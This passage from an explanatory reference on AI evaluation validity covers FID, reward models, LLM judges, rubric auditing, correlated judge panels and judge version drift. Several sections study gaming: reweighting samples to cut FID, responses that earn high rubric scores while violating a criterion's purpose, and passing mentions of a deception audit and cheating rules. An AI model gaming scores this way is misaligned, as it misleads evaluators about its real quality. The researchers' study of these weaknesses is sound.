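| Target meaning, I | What each expression ought to mean | A landmark's position for a colour, a step of one unit for a direction, and their sum for a command |
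| Metric, d | How to measure the size of an error | Straight-line distance |
| Reference distribution, P | Which cases count, and how heavily | All eight commands, equally |
| Threats, U | Disturbances that ought not to change the meaning much | Shifts of up to 0.5 in the agent's internal state |
| Tolerance, τ | The largest error that still counts as success | 0.5 |

The agent interpreted all six single words to within 0.098 units. It carried out seven of the eight commands and missed RED WEST, one of two commands withheld from its training, by 0.580. Adding the agent's interpretations of RED and WEST would have given a point inside the tolerance. The agent therefore interpreted both words correctly but combined them wrongly, which its success rate of 87.5% would not have shown.

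With a tolerance of 0.6, the same agent would have succeeded on all eight commands. Quigley and Maynard prove that changing the auditor's standard in this way alters the report but not the system's own mappings. This follows directly from how they separate the standard from the mappings, so it is more a bookkeeping rule than a discovery, but it still guards against mistaking a new definition for a better system.

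The threats must be defined just as exactly, because worst-case and average effects can differ widely. A shift of size 0.5 in the internal state moved the agent's interpretation by 0.840 units in the worst case, but by only 0.095 on average over 256 random directions. Quigley and Maynard's definition uses the worst case. They set no limits for acceptable accuracy or robustness in this audit, so the audit reports measurements on those points but no pass or fail result.

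The overclaiming specification includes a target, a set of cases and a pass mark for the judge, but no declared threats. It doesn't specify which rewordings of a summary should leave the verdict unchanged. Controlled edits can fill this gap.

### What the weights leave open

A judge's weights, prompt and settings together determine its response to every possible input, so they define the function more exactly than any written definition could. This is a specification by input and output, which pairs each article and summary with a verdict. The written definition of overclaiming, as going beyond what a study's methods and results support, is a specification by meaning. It determines what the verdict should be, even in cases the judge gets wrong.

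If the weights were the only standard, the judge could never be wrong, because its output would be correct by definition. The physicist Percy Bridgman took a similar position in 1927, when he wrote that a concept is synonymous with the operations used to measure it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this view automatically makes every measuring operation reliable. It also means that each operation defines a separate concept. In the deception audit, GPT-5.5's reported rate depended on the judge. On Bridgman's view, every judge's figure would be right for its own kind of deception, and a developer deciding whether to release the model would still not know which kind mattered.

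Agreement between verdicts on a set of cases doesn't identify the construct either. Suppose that, among the 40 known-answer items, every summary that overclaims is under 100 words and every sound one is longer. A judge that weighs evidence and a judge that counts words would both get all 40 right. Adding a long summary that overclaims would distinguish the two judges, but some other property might still coincide with overclaiming across the larger set.

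The ordering condition has the same weakness. A mapping that ranks systems correctly by overclaiming also ranks them correctly by any other attribute that puts them in the same order. Three systems have six possible rankings without ties, so an unrelated attribute has a one in six chance of producing the same ranking.

Even a complete table of a judge's verdicts would have to be compared with a table of correct verdicts, which has to come from the specification by meaning. Quigley and Maynard accept a version of this objection to their own framework. Agreement with the declared target may show only that a system conforms to an analyst's choice of meanings. Writing that choice down doesn't justify it, but does let other people inspect it and try a different one.

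They also count any readout the auditor supplies as part of the measuring instrument and treat the results as conditional on it. The judge in the overclaiming evaluation is such a readout, so its verdicts are evidence about the summarizing model only to the extent that it applies the definition correctly.

### Whether there is an order to preserve

Geologists rank minerals by hardness with a scratch test, in which the harder mineral marks the softer one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*, the test doesn't involve measuring any other quantity. It is hard to name a comparable test for reasoning ability. Evaluators usually call system *a* more capable than system *b* because *a* scored higher. But if a ≿ b means only that M(a) ≥ M(b), the ordering condition holds for every M, including one that scores systems by the length of their names,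 so the theory provides no support for the score.

Psychologists faced an earlier form of this objection. The physicist Norman Campbell argued that measurement requires an operation like laying rods end to end, and that psychology has none. Stevens replied that any consistent rule for assigning numbers counts as measurement. Luce and Suppes agree with Campbell that the rule needs a basis in observation, but not that joining objects is the only one. A main example is additive conjoint measurement, which Luce and John Tukey published in 1964. It constructs interval scales for two factors from the order of their joint effects. For example, the order of people's preferences among rewards that vary in size and delay can be used to construct a scale for each factor.

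Perrier suggests this method for AI, where it would treat a result as the joint effect of a system and a task. One of its conditions is that if a system does better than another on any task, it can't do worse on any other task. Models that lead on different tasks violate this condition, so their results cannot yield a single additive scale of capability.

Claims about order alone require less, and for narrower constructs an independent order is often available. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) checks judges' ratings against answers already known to be right or wrong. Without seeing the correct answer, the judges gave right answers an average of 3.91 out of 5 and wrong answers 2.32. The judges had no part in deciding which answers were right, so the comparison tests whether their ratings follow the intended order. It doesn't establish that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the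 step from 3 to 4. For overclaiming, specialists can supply the order by reading an article and comparing two summaries of it, and although they make mistakes, their judgement does not depend on M.

Language models seem to be better at ordering texts than at placing them on a numerical scale. According to *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), models asked for a number tend to reuse a few values and avoid the extremes, while comparisons between two texts are more stable when the prompt or the model changes. *Rating the Raters* (2026) compares a hate-speech scale built only from language models' ratings with one built from people's ratings. Some items had different positions on the two scales, but the resulting scores put the material in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.916, where 1 means identical order. This is good evidence that the models can reproduce the human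 ranking, though both scales could be measuring something that merely accompanies hate speech.

A buyer choosing between two summarizers needs only a ranking, but judging whether the better one is good enough takes a rate and a limit to compare it with. The count of overclaiming summaries supplies the rate, as long as the claim is only about how often the model overclaims.

Some comparisons do not produce a full order. *Towards Ordinal Data Science* (2023) points out that the representational theory allows only linear orders, in which every object is ranked against every other, and proposes extending the theory to non-numerical scales. On such a scale, the deception audit could rank Opus 4.7 above Grok 4.3 and leave GPT-5.5 unranked against both.

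## Measuring distance in a learned feature space

Since 2017, researchers have ranked image generators mainly by one number, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It measures how closely a generator's images resemble real ones in realism and variety, and a lower FID counts as better. Its features come from Inception-v3, a neural network that learned them by training to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of a labelled collection called ImageNet. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (Wu, 2026) traces the distance itself to a 1957 paper by the mathematician Maurice Fréchet.

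### From images to a number

Computing FID takes four steps.

1. Collect a set of real images and a set of generated ones, usually 50,000 of each.
2. Pass every image through Inception-v3 and keep the activations of its second-to-last layer, which are 2,048 numbers per image.
3. Fit a Gaussian (a bell curve in 2,048 dimensions) to each set. This takes the mean μ of each number and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together.
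4. Compute the distance between the two Gaussians.

With μ₁ and Σ₁ for the real images and μ₂ and Σ₂ for the generated ones, the formula is

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The first term is the squared distance between the means. The second term compares the spreads, where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The classifier supplies φ in the measurement function M, but no rule *g* gives a verdict on each case, because FID compares two whole sets and has no value for a single image.

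With one feature, the formula reduces to (difference of means)² + (difference of standard deviations)². Suppose the feature responds to background clutter, and its values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on real images, and a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5 on generated ones. The distance is (0 − 0.5)² + (1 − 1.5)² = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

If the feature responds to brightness instead, the distance between the same two sets of images is 0 when both have a mean brightness of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The clutter and brightness calculations are both correct, but neither would change if every generated face had three eyes, unless that affected clutter or brightness.

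The distance can also be 0 when the two sets of images differ in the feature itself. If half the generated images score −1 for clutter and half score +1, their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1, like the real images, yet none of them has a middling amount of clutter. Luzi, Ortiz Marrero and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating generative networks using Gaussian mixtures of image features*, tested all 2,048 Inception features on 50,000 ImageNet photographs and found that none followed a Gaussian. They proposed fitting a mixture of several Gaussians to each set. This can detect the difference in clutter, but not differences that the features leave out.

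FID also depends on details that people easily omit. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) measured an FID of 5.30 for one face generator with TensorFlow's copy of Inception-v3, and 3.69 with PyTorch's. Using 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images instead of 50,000 of each raised the first figure to 11.65.

### Seat belts and faces

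ImageNet has no category for a person or a face. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suspected that this mattered, because Inception-v3 computes its ImageNet category scores from the 2,048 features in a single linear step. They studied StyleGAN2, then a leading generator. It is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to fool a discriminator, a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones.

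"The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance" mapped which parts of an image affect FID. It computed the statistics for 49,999 generated images, added one more, and calculated how strongly FID would respond to changes in that image's activations, showing the result as a heat map. In portraits, the most influential regions were usually outside the face and coincided with whatever ImageNet object the classifier had detected, such as a seat belt, a bow tie or a mortarboard. In pictures of cats, which ImageNet covers well, the influential regions were more often on the animal. In a check on the maps, adding noise to the half of each image marked as important raised FID more than adding noise to the other half.

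Next they lowered FID without altering any images. They ran the classifier on the real portraits, counted how many fell into each category, and selected generated portraits to match those counts. This cut FID from 5.30 to 4.70. For a stronger test, they generated 250,000 portraits, adjusted a weight for each one to minimize FID, and drew 50,000 portraits according to those weights. FID fell to 1.78, although random samples looked no better than before. The same procedure cut FID by 42% to 72% on the five datasets they tried.

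They also measured the reweighted portraits with features from other networks.

| Network | What it learned from | Distance before | Distance after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet categories | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66.4% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet categories | 6.11 | 3.85 | −37.0% |
| SwAV | Images without category labels | 1.42 | 1.24 | −12.7% |
| CLIP | Images paired with captions | 2.76 | 2.64 | −4.3% |

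The improvement is smaller for networks less closely related to ImageNet categories, which is strong evidence that most of the improvement came from matching those categories. However, the researchers were deliberately trying to lower FID, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same effect occurs in ordinary research.

Projected FastGAN is an accidental case, because its discriminator uses a network already trained on ImageNet. When it and StyleGAN2 had about the same FID on portraits, Projected FastGAN's faces had more distortions, and the distance computed with CLIP favoured StyleGAN2 by roughly 40%.

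The human ratings come from *Projected GANs Converge Faster* (2021), which introduced the method. When raters judged the realism of portraits, they chose real photographs 61% of the time, a version of StyleGAN2 32% and the projected GAN 5%. But across all ten datasets in that study, they preferred the projected GAN to StyleGAN2 by 25% to 15%. *Ensembling Off-the-shelf Models for GAN Training* (2021) also gave the discriminator pretrained networks, and there people's preferences agreed with the improvement in FID. They chose the new method's images over StyleGAN2's 53.8% of the time for portraits, 60.5% for churches and 63.5% for cats. Pretraining therefore doesn't always make FID misleading, but it is impossible to tell from FID alone when it has.

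Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still considered FID reliable for detecting failed training and tracking one model's progress. They trusted it less for comparing models with different designs or training methods, which is what a leaderboard does.

### Changing the distance or the network

*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) reported the largest human study of the period. More than 1,000 paid participants made 207,000 judgements about images from 41 models trained on four datasets. For each judgement, a participant saw one image and decided whether it was real or fake. A model did well if people often mistook its images for real ones.

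Diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step, fooled people most often on three of the four datasets, but GANs often had better FID scores. Stein and colleagues checked whether a lack of variety explained the diffusion models' worse scores and found that it did not.

Stein and colleagues then tried other networks. ConvNeXt, a more modern classifier trained on more categories, produced heat maps with the same narrow focus on single objects. DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, responded to more of the scene, and they report that using it removed the disagreement with human raters. The raters judged only realism, so their answers can't confirm that a DINOv2 distance measures variety correctly.

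Changing the distance formula made much less difference. For any given network, the Fréchet distance and a kernel distance, which doesn't assume Gaussians, ranked the models almost identically. Similarly, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had found that their reweighted portraits also cut the Kernel Inception Distance, which uses the same Inception features, by 87.5%.

### Better than real photographs

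*Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) presents a practical way to train a generator to minimize FID directly. The lowest FID achieved was 0.72. Real ImageNet photographs outside the reference set have an FID of 1.68, so by this measure the generated images were closer to the reference set than other real photographs were. But in a study where 17 people judged images, a generator with an FID of 0.77 still lost to the real photographs. FID therefore fails the ordering condition from the previous section, at least if the construct is realism as people judge it.

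Yang and colleagues repeated the training with other networks in place of Inception-v3. To put the results on a common scale, they divided each generator's distance from the reference set by the distance between real photographs and that set, measuring both with the same network. A ratio of 1 means the generated images are as close to the reference set as real photographs are. Each row of the table is a version of one generator, and each column is a network used to measure it.

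| Distance minimized in training | Inception | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.98 | 1.93 | 10.13 | 13.81 | 31.03 | 23.30 |
| Inception | 0.48 | 1.26 | 7.52 | 8.51 | 26.02 | 21.07 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.98 | 0.34 | 4.93 | 7.48 | 17.38 | 19.66 |
| DINOv2 | 2.91 | 2.14 | 2.11 | 10.88 | 16.92 | 15.83 |
| MAE | 3.83 | 1.92 | 5.30 | 1.11 | 14.44 | 13.19 |
| SigLIP | 4.60 | 2.69 | 4.27 | 9.09 | 3.61 | 10.84 |

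For each network, the version trained on that network has the best ratio. Training on DINOv2 cut the DINOv2 ratio from 10.13 to 2.11 but raised the Inception ratio from 1.98 to 2.91, so whether the change counts as an improvement depends on which network is used to measure it. The networks do have something in common, since all five kinds of training improved the CLIP ratio even though none of them used CLIP.

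From looking at the samples, Yang and colleagues thought that the versions trained on newer networks drew objects better than the version with the lowest FID. Their human study didn't compare these versions with one another.

The choice of network can also change how generators rank, even when they were not trained on these distances. In the same study, DDT-XL is closer to real photographs than RAE-XL when distance is measured with ConvNeXt features (1.02 against 1.79), but RAE-XL is closer with DINOv2 features (2.11 against 4.26). A newer network can correct a known fault, as DINOv2 did for diffusion models, but it introduces its own biases.

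Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, developed a way to see some of those preferences. They split the distance into a sum of contributions from separate directions in the feature space. The FID between images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 and photographs from COCO was 14.6, and one direction out of 2,048 accounted for 24% of it. They compared that direction with 24 photographic concepts, and it best matched simplicity of composition. The generated images contained fewer objects than the photographs. The largest direction in DINOv2's features had a similar meaning, so changing the network didn't change this preference.

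Their result explains why giving Stable Diffusion more steps to remove noise raises its score from ImageReward, a reward model for images, but worsens its FID. Two thirds of the increase in FID lies along the simplicity direction. The worse FID is correct if the construct is resemblance to COCO, which has many cluttered scenes, but it misleads anyone who reads it as a measure of the quality of individual images.

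In Lee and Kim's study of artificially distorted video clips, the network used to extract features determined whether flicker or differences in the appearance of single frames contributed more to the distance. Appearance contributed more with features from I3D, a network trained to recognize actions, while flicker contributed more with features from VideoMAE-v2, a newer network.

### What recent papers report

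FID was still the usual measure in late 2025. A results table in *What matters for Representation Alignment* (2025) gives FID and four other long-established scores. *PixelDiT* (2025) uses FID and the older Inception Score to test the benefit of aligning a generator's internal features with DINOv2's during training. After 80 epochs, FID was 2.36 with this alignment and 6.58 without it. A DINOv2 distance would have been a poor check on that result, because the alignment had already trained the generator towards DINOv2's features.

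Yang and colleagues proposed averaging the ratios from all six networks in the table above, a score they call FDr⁶. Several later papers adopted it. *Sphere Encoder 2* (2026) prioritizes it over FID, and *Align the Pair, Not the Sample* (2026) reports FID alongside averages over five and six networks. *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) uses up to 14 networks and evaluates with a different distance from the one it minimizes in training.

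A distance averaged over several networks is harder to manipulate. Yang and colleagues deliberately overtrained a generator on Inception-based scores. Its FID improved from 3.31 to 2.09, but its images had unnatural colours and obvious artefacts. Its FDr⁶, which averages over several networks, worsened from 13.70 to 50.66.

Networks with large ratios still dominate the average, however, and SigLIP and CLIP together make up two thirds of that starting value of 13.70. The average also makes a generator look better than it is if the generator was trained on some of the same networks. Yang and colleagues' best model for images of 256 by 256 pixels has an FDr⁶ of 1.89, but its ratios average 1.09 on the three networks used in its training and 2.69 on the other three. Training did improve the model on those other three, where the average had been 6.09, but the FDr⁶ overstates how close the model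 is to real photographs.

*AdvFD* (2026) and *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) deal with this by reporting a separate average for the three networks not used in training. This protects against tuning to particular networks, but not against a fault that none of them detects. Yang and colleagues believe that such faults exist and also recommend human comparisons.

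### Distances between texts

Text metrics use embeddings in similar ways. BERTScore compares a text with a reference by matching each word's embedding to the most similar one in the other text. MAUVE, like FID, compares the distributions of embeddings from two collections. The problem with seat belts doesn't arise here, because these embeddings come from language models rather than an ImageNet classifier, but the scores still depend on what the network learned to represent.

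Suppose an evaluator measures overclaiming by the distance between the embeddings of a study and its summary. Deleting "may" from the summary's main conclusion changes one word and turns a sound summary into an overclaiming one, while rewriting the whole summary in plainer language changes nearly every word and may leave the claim intact. If the embedding responds mainly to topic and wording, the sound rewrite will be further from the study than the overclaiming summary. An evaluator can test for this by making such edits deliberately, as a later section describes.

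The advice about held-out networks also applies to embedding models. If a developer used an embedding model to train or select a summarizer, a good score from that model is weak evidence, and the evaluator should add a score from an unrelated one. The specification should state the exact version of the embedding model and the number of texts, for the same reason that it should state which copy of Inception-v3 was used.

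Lee and Kim's audit of Protein FID is a useful warning for anyone explaining a distance between texts. This metric computes the Fréchet distance from a protein model's embeddings of tokens, the discrete units that language models also use. Earlier researchers had partly attributed the gap between generated and reference proteins to a shortage of beta sheets, a common folded shape. Lee and Kim found that the direction separating beta sheets from alpha helices, the other main shape, accounted for little of the gap, and that most of it lay along a single direction associated with how regular the structures were.

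## Language models and reward models as scorers

An evaluator who measures the distance between embeddings doesn't specify which features the embeddings should capture. People guide reward models and judges more directly, because developers train a reward model on examples of what people prefer and evaluators give a judge written instructions.

### How a reward model produces a number

According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers usually build a reward model by adding a small final layer to a language model. The layer turns the model's last internal state into a single number, r(x, y), for an output y given a prompt x. They train it on pairs of outputs for the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model connects the scores with people's preferences:

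P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Suppose a reward model scores a cautious summary of a study at 2.3 and an exaggerated one at 1.3. The difference is 1, and σ(1) = 1/(1 + 0.37) = 0.73, so the model predicts that people would prefer the cautious summary about 73% of the time. A difference of 2 would give 88%, and equal scores would give 50%.

During training, the penalty for each pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The penalty is 0.31 if people chose the cautious summary and 1.31 if they chose the exaggerated one. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty.

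Scores of 102.3 and 101.3 would give the same 73%, so a score of 2.3 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating a reward model as an absolute measuring device. Scores for different prompts also aren't comparable, because the two responses in each training pair share a prompt. Adding 5 to every score for one article and nothing to the scores for the next would change none of the predictions. An evaluator can compare two summarizers' average scores on the same articles, where such additions cancel out, but not on different articles. No particular score marks the point at which a summary starts to overclaim.

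*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions, which often fail in practice. The formula assumes that preferences are transitive, that one number captures everything people care about, and that it doesn't matter who made the comparisons. If some annotators prefer caution and others prefer readability, the score blends the two in whatever proportion the training pairs contain.

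### How a judge produces a number

A judge produces text, and getting a number out of the text takes several steps.

1. The evaluator writes a prompt with the criterion, the material to assess, the scale and the required format of the answer.
2. The judge generates its reasoning, if the prompt asks for any, and then a verdict.
3. Ordinary code, called a parser, finds the verdict in the text and converts it to a number.

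An evaluator might prompt the judge for a single score, such as a rating from 1 to 5 on the last line, or show it two outputs labelled A and B and ask which is better. Judges sometimes favour an output because of its position, so careful evaluators run each pair in both orders, or at least randomize the order.

The parser also needs a rule for answers it can't parse, which could be counted as passes, counted as fails or left out. As with METR's rule for cheating, this choice can change the score.

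### What the designer sets and what training settles

The designer of a judge-based evaluation sets the criterion, the rubric and the scale. The designer of a reward model chooses the training pairs and the base language model. The weights learned in training determine the rest. If a summary adds "may" but drops a 90-day limit, for example, the weights determine whether the extra caution makes up for the missing limit. They also determine whether "patients with joint disease" counts as a wider group than "patients with osteoarthritis", unless the rubric covers that case, and how much length, layout or a confident tone affects the score, though the designer probably wanted these last three to have no effect.

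*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models trained on different base models, with the same training pairs and settings, had lasting differences in the values they favoured. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models rank the outputs of their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do, and that this effect remained after separating the models by training data. Scoring a Llama-based summarizer with a Llama-based reward model may therefore give the summarizer a small advantage.

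### Auditing a rubric

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) treats a rubric as a measurement specification, because changing the rubric makes the same judge a different evaluator. It focuses on rubrics reused across many prompts, where one flaw can affect a whole benchmark. For example, a judge using a rubric for "helpful, factual, and clear" answers may give a high score to a fluent reply that invents a 60-day return period when the shop's policy allows 30 days.

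They check four properties of a rubric:

- Structure: Three language models vote on whether each criterion covers a single behaviour, avoids contradicting itself, concerns something visible in the record, gives concrete conditions for high and low scores, and makes clear when it applies.
- Reliability: They measure whether different judges agree, whether one judge changes its preference when run again, and whether scores survive a rewording of the rubric.
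- Preference fit: They measure how often the criteria apply, how many independent qualities they capture, and how well a judge using them predicts which of two responses people preferred.
- Resistance to gaming: They estimate how often a response can earn a high score while violating the purpose of the criterion. A separate model, which doesn't see the score, decides whether it does.

Roy and colleagues compared rubrics from six methods, including their own, on four collections of human preferences. No method did best on every check. High agreement between judges does not guarantee that a rubric is hard to game. Inverse CAI's rubrics had the second-highest agreement, 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but were the easiest to game, with a success rate of 51.7%. AgentEval's rubrics combined the highest agreement, 0.58, with a gaming success rate of only 33.0%. Auto-Rubric's were the hardest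 to game, at 29.7%, but had the lowest agreement, 0.32.

Their own method has a language model list the differences between preferred and rejected responses in 1,000 pairs, then merges the lists into about 20 criteria. Some criteria (brevity might be one) separate the responses well but don't predict which one people chose. Selecting criteria on which the preferred response usually scored higher raised the judges' accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6% (guessing would give 50%). Separately, they rewrote criteria to close loopholes, for instance by capping the score when a response fails a key requirement. This cut successful gaming from 46.4% to 36.0% and lowered agreement only slightly, from 0.531 to 0.519.

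Qwen3-32B, the smallest judge in the accuracy test, was less accurate with the improved rubric than with no rubric. The gaming rates are approximate, since human annotators confirmed only 72.7% of the violations that the checking model reported.

The accuracy figures also indicate roughly how much a rubric can constrain the weights. When judges read the whole rubric and gave one verdict, switching between three judges changed accuracy by 2.9 to 5.1 points, depending on the rubric. When they scored every criterion before the verdict, switching judges changed accuracy by 1.6 to 3.5 points, while the spread between rubrics grew from about 3 points to about 5. Scoring each criterion first seems to give the written rubric more influence over the result.

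### Replacing the judge

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, studied what happens when an evaluator changes the judge but keeps the outputs the same. The eight judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters and four successive MiniMax releases (M2, M2.1, M2.5 and M2.7). They divide reliability into four components: whether verdicts match reference labels, whether irrelevant changes alter verdicts, whether judges' errors are independent, and whether people can reconstruct from the logs how a verdict was reached. The first is closer to what this reference calls validity.

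A larger judge was not always more accurate. The table shows the percentage of verdicts from the smallest and largest Qwen3 models that matched the labels.

| Dataset | Task | 1.7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | Choose between two responses in deliberately difficult pairs | 46.3 | 67.8 |
| PandaLM | Choose between two responses on varied topics | 77.9 | 76.9 |
| Chatbot Arena | Choose between two responses that the public compared | 62.5 | 68.8 |
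| Judge's Verdict | Rate technical answers on three levels | 59.5 | 53.0 |

The last dataset has only 200 items, so the drop there could be due to chance. Across all comparisons between neighbouring sizes or releases, only two gains remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, both between models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. No MiniMax release was reliably better than the one before it.

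Stronger judges were less biased, but still biased. Swapping the order of the two responses changed the smallest Qwen3 model's verdict in 32.0% of the LLMBar pairs. For the MiniMax models, the figure was between 11.7% and 14.7%, with the newest release at the top of that range. A measure of verbosity bias, based on adding harmless padding to a response, fell from 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model to about 0.13 for MiniMax. (A later section covers audits that use such edits systematically.)

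The study's own software shows how the fourth component can go wrong. In one experiment, pairs of judges debated before giving a final verdict, and one pair's final verdicts were 31.7 points more accurate than its first-round verdicts. But the parser recorded "A" whenever it couldn't read a first-round answer, and the software didn't count how often that happened. Yang, Hou and Yang therefore don't credit the gain to the debate.

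### Panels of judges that make the same mistakes

Evaluators often ask several judges and take the majority verdict. This works well if the judges err independently, because the others are then likely to outvote one judge's mistake. Yang, Hou and Yang found that repeated votes from one judge are far from independent. On LLMBar, the errors of repeated Qwen3 votes had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, and using five votes instead of one raised the smallest model's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

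Using judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The 1,000 items each had labels from 100 people, and a judge erred if it disagreed with the majority of them. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, their votes carry as much information as

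k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 9/4.13, or about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could never bring it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten open models, whose votes were equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes. Differences in model family, prompt style and training seed did not remove the shared errors.

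It is less clear whether a panel is still worth running. In Kohli's main test, the panel scored 72.0% and the best single judge 71.8%. On a second dataset, the best judge beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7%. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, the panel outperformed every one of its members, even though its 21 judge configurations amounted to only about 2.6 independent votes. Kohli's best judge was a different model on each of the two datasets, and identifying it required the human labels. A panel protects an evaluator who has no human labels from picking a bad judge, but a unanimous verdict is only weak evidence that the verdict is right.

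The overclaiming specification lets an evaluator conclude that one model overclaims less than another only if two additional judges rank the two models the same way. At Kohli's average correlation, three judges are equivalent to about 1.7 independent judges. The rule is still useful, but agreement among the three judges is much weaker evidence than three independent confirmations.

### A new version is a new instrument

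A judge can also change without the evaluator choosing a different one, when its provider releases an update. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe a judge's score as

score = h(u₁q₁ + u₂q₂ + … + b)

where q₁, q₂ and so on are the judge's assessments of separate qualities, such as soundness and novelty, which nobody observes directly. Each u is the importance of a quality, b is overall leniency, and h is an increasing curve that converts the total to the scale. A new version can change any of these. Zhang and Yang had old and new versions of three open models score proposals for machine-learning research, and each pair behaved differently.

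- Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. This is mainly a change in b, and an evaluator can correct the average.
- Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. It also reordered the proposals, which no conversion of old scores into new ones can undo.
- Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each, and its lists of defects distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones, but the number had lost almost all its information. Rewording the prompt recovered some of the spread, and the same model had no such problem when scoring code reviews.

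Changing the version replaced 37% of the proposals in the top 30% for Qwen, 39% for Gemma and 59% for Mistral. Much of this turnover was noise, since running the same version twice also changed which proposals made the top 30%. The update added 12 percentage points to that turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral, so Gemma's update was the most disruptive for anyone choosing the best proposals.

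These changes make it hard to compare scores over time. Suppose that in January judge 1 flags 20% of model a₁'s summaries as overclaiming, and in June judge 2 flags 30% of model a₂'s. If the evaluator saved the January summaries and judge 2 flags 27% of them, the ten-point rise splits into two parts:

M₂(a₂) − M₁(a₁) = [M₂(a₂) − M₂(a₁)] + [M₂(a₁) − M₁(a₁)] = 3 + 7

Seven of the ten points come from the new judge. Without the saved summaries, a reader would probably conclude that the newer model exaggerates much more. If judge 1 is still available, the evaluator can also run it on the June summaries, which gives a second way to split the rise. The two splits may differ, because a judge that weighs the criteria differently may measure a different gap between the models.

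*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) applies the same idea to products that companies monitor continuously. The current judge regularly rescores a fixed set of human-labeled items, and a lasting shift in those scores counts as a change in the judge. In a test that replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method attributed the shift in scores to the judge in all 60 runs.

The fixed items have to resemble the cases that matter. Zhang and Yang found GPT-5.5 stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on 48 fixed items, but by 0.73 on the wider pool. They recommend checking a new version with about 200 calls before relying on it. The evaluator should reject the version if its scores bunch together, rescore the old material if the ranking has changed, and recalibrate if only the average has moved. Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing most of their data, and only the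 diagnosis has been tested on two later pairs of models.

### Agreement with people

Evaluators accept these problems because many criteria have no fixed rule. For example, a word list can't detect that a summary has stretched a result about hip and knee replacements to all surgery, because that requires some grasp of what both the summary and its source mean. Judges are also cheap. Li estimates that a call to a strong judge costs roughly $0.0016 for a text of about 600 tokens, so scoring a thousand texts of that length costs less than two dollars.

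Some studies also find that judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Croxford and colleagues in which a judge reached human-level agreement on summaries of electronic health records. Yang, Hou and Yang compared judges with people using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The best judge scored 0.62 on the technical answers, where people scored 0.56, but it scored 0.75 on PandaLM, where people scored 0.92.

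Kappa is a better guide than raw agreement. If 90% of summaries are sound, a judge that calls every summary sound agrees with the specialists 90% of the time but detects no overclaiming, and its kappa is 0.

High agreement between a judge and human raters on a random sample of an evaluation's cases is good evidence that the judge can replace those raters on similar cases. It is weak evidence about other material or the next version of the judge, and it does not establish that the raters were measuring the construct. If both the raters and the judge trust confident prose, they will agree on summaries that mislead them both. Agreement also does not show which features the judge responds to, so later sections cover controlled edits and readings of internal activations.

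Two scorers can agree about which systems are better and still disagree about individual outputs. Han and colleagues had five models interpret remarks from interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged all the interpretations, and trained raters scored a sample of 60. Claude and the raters ranked the same two models lowest but ordered the top three differently. The rank correlation was 0.60, which could easily be due to chance with only five models.

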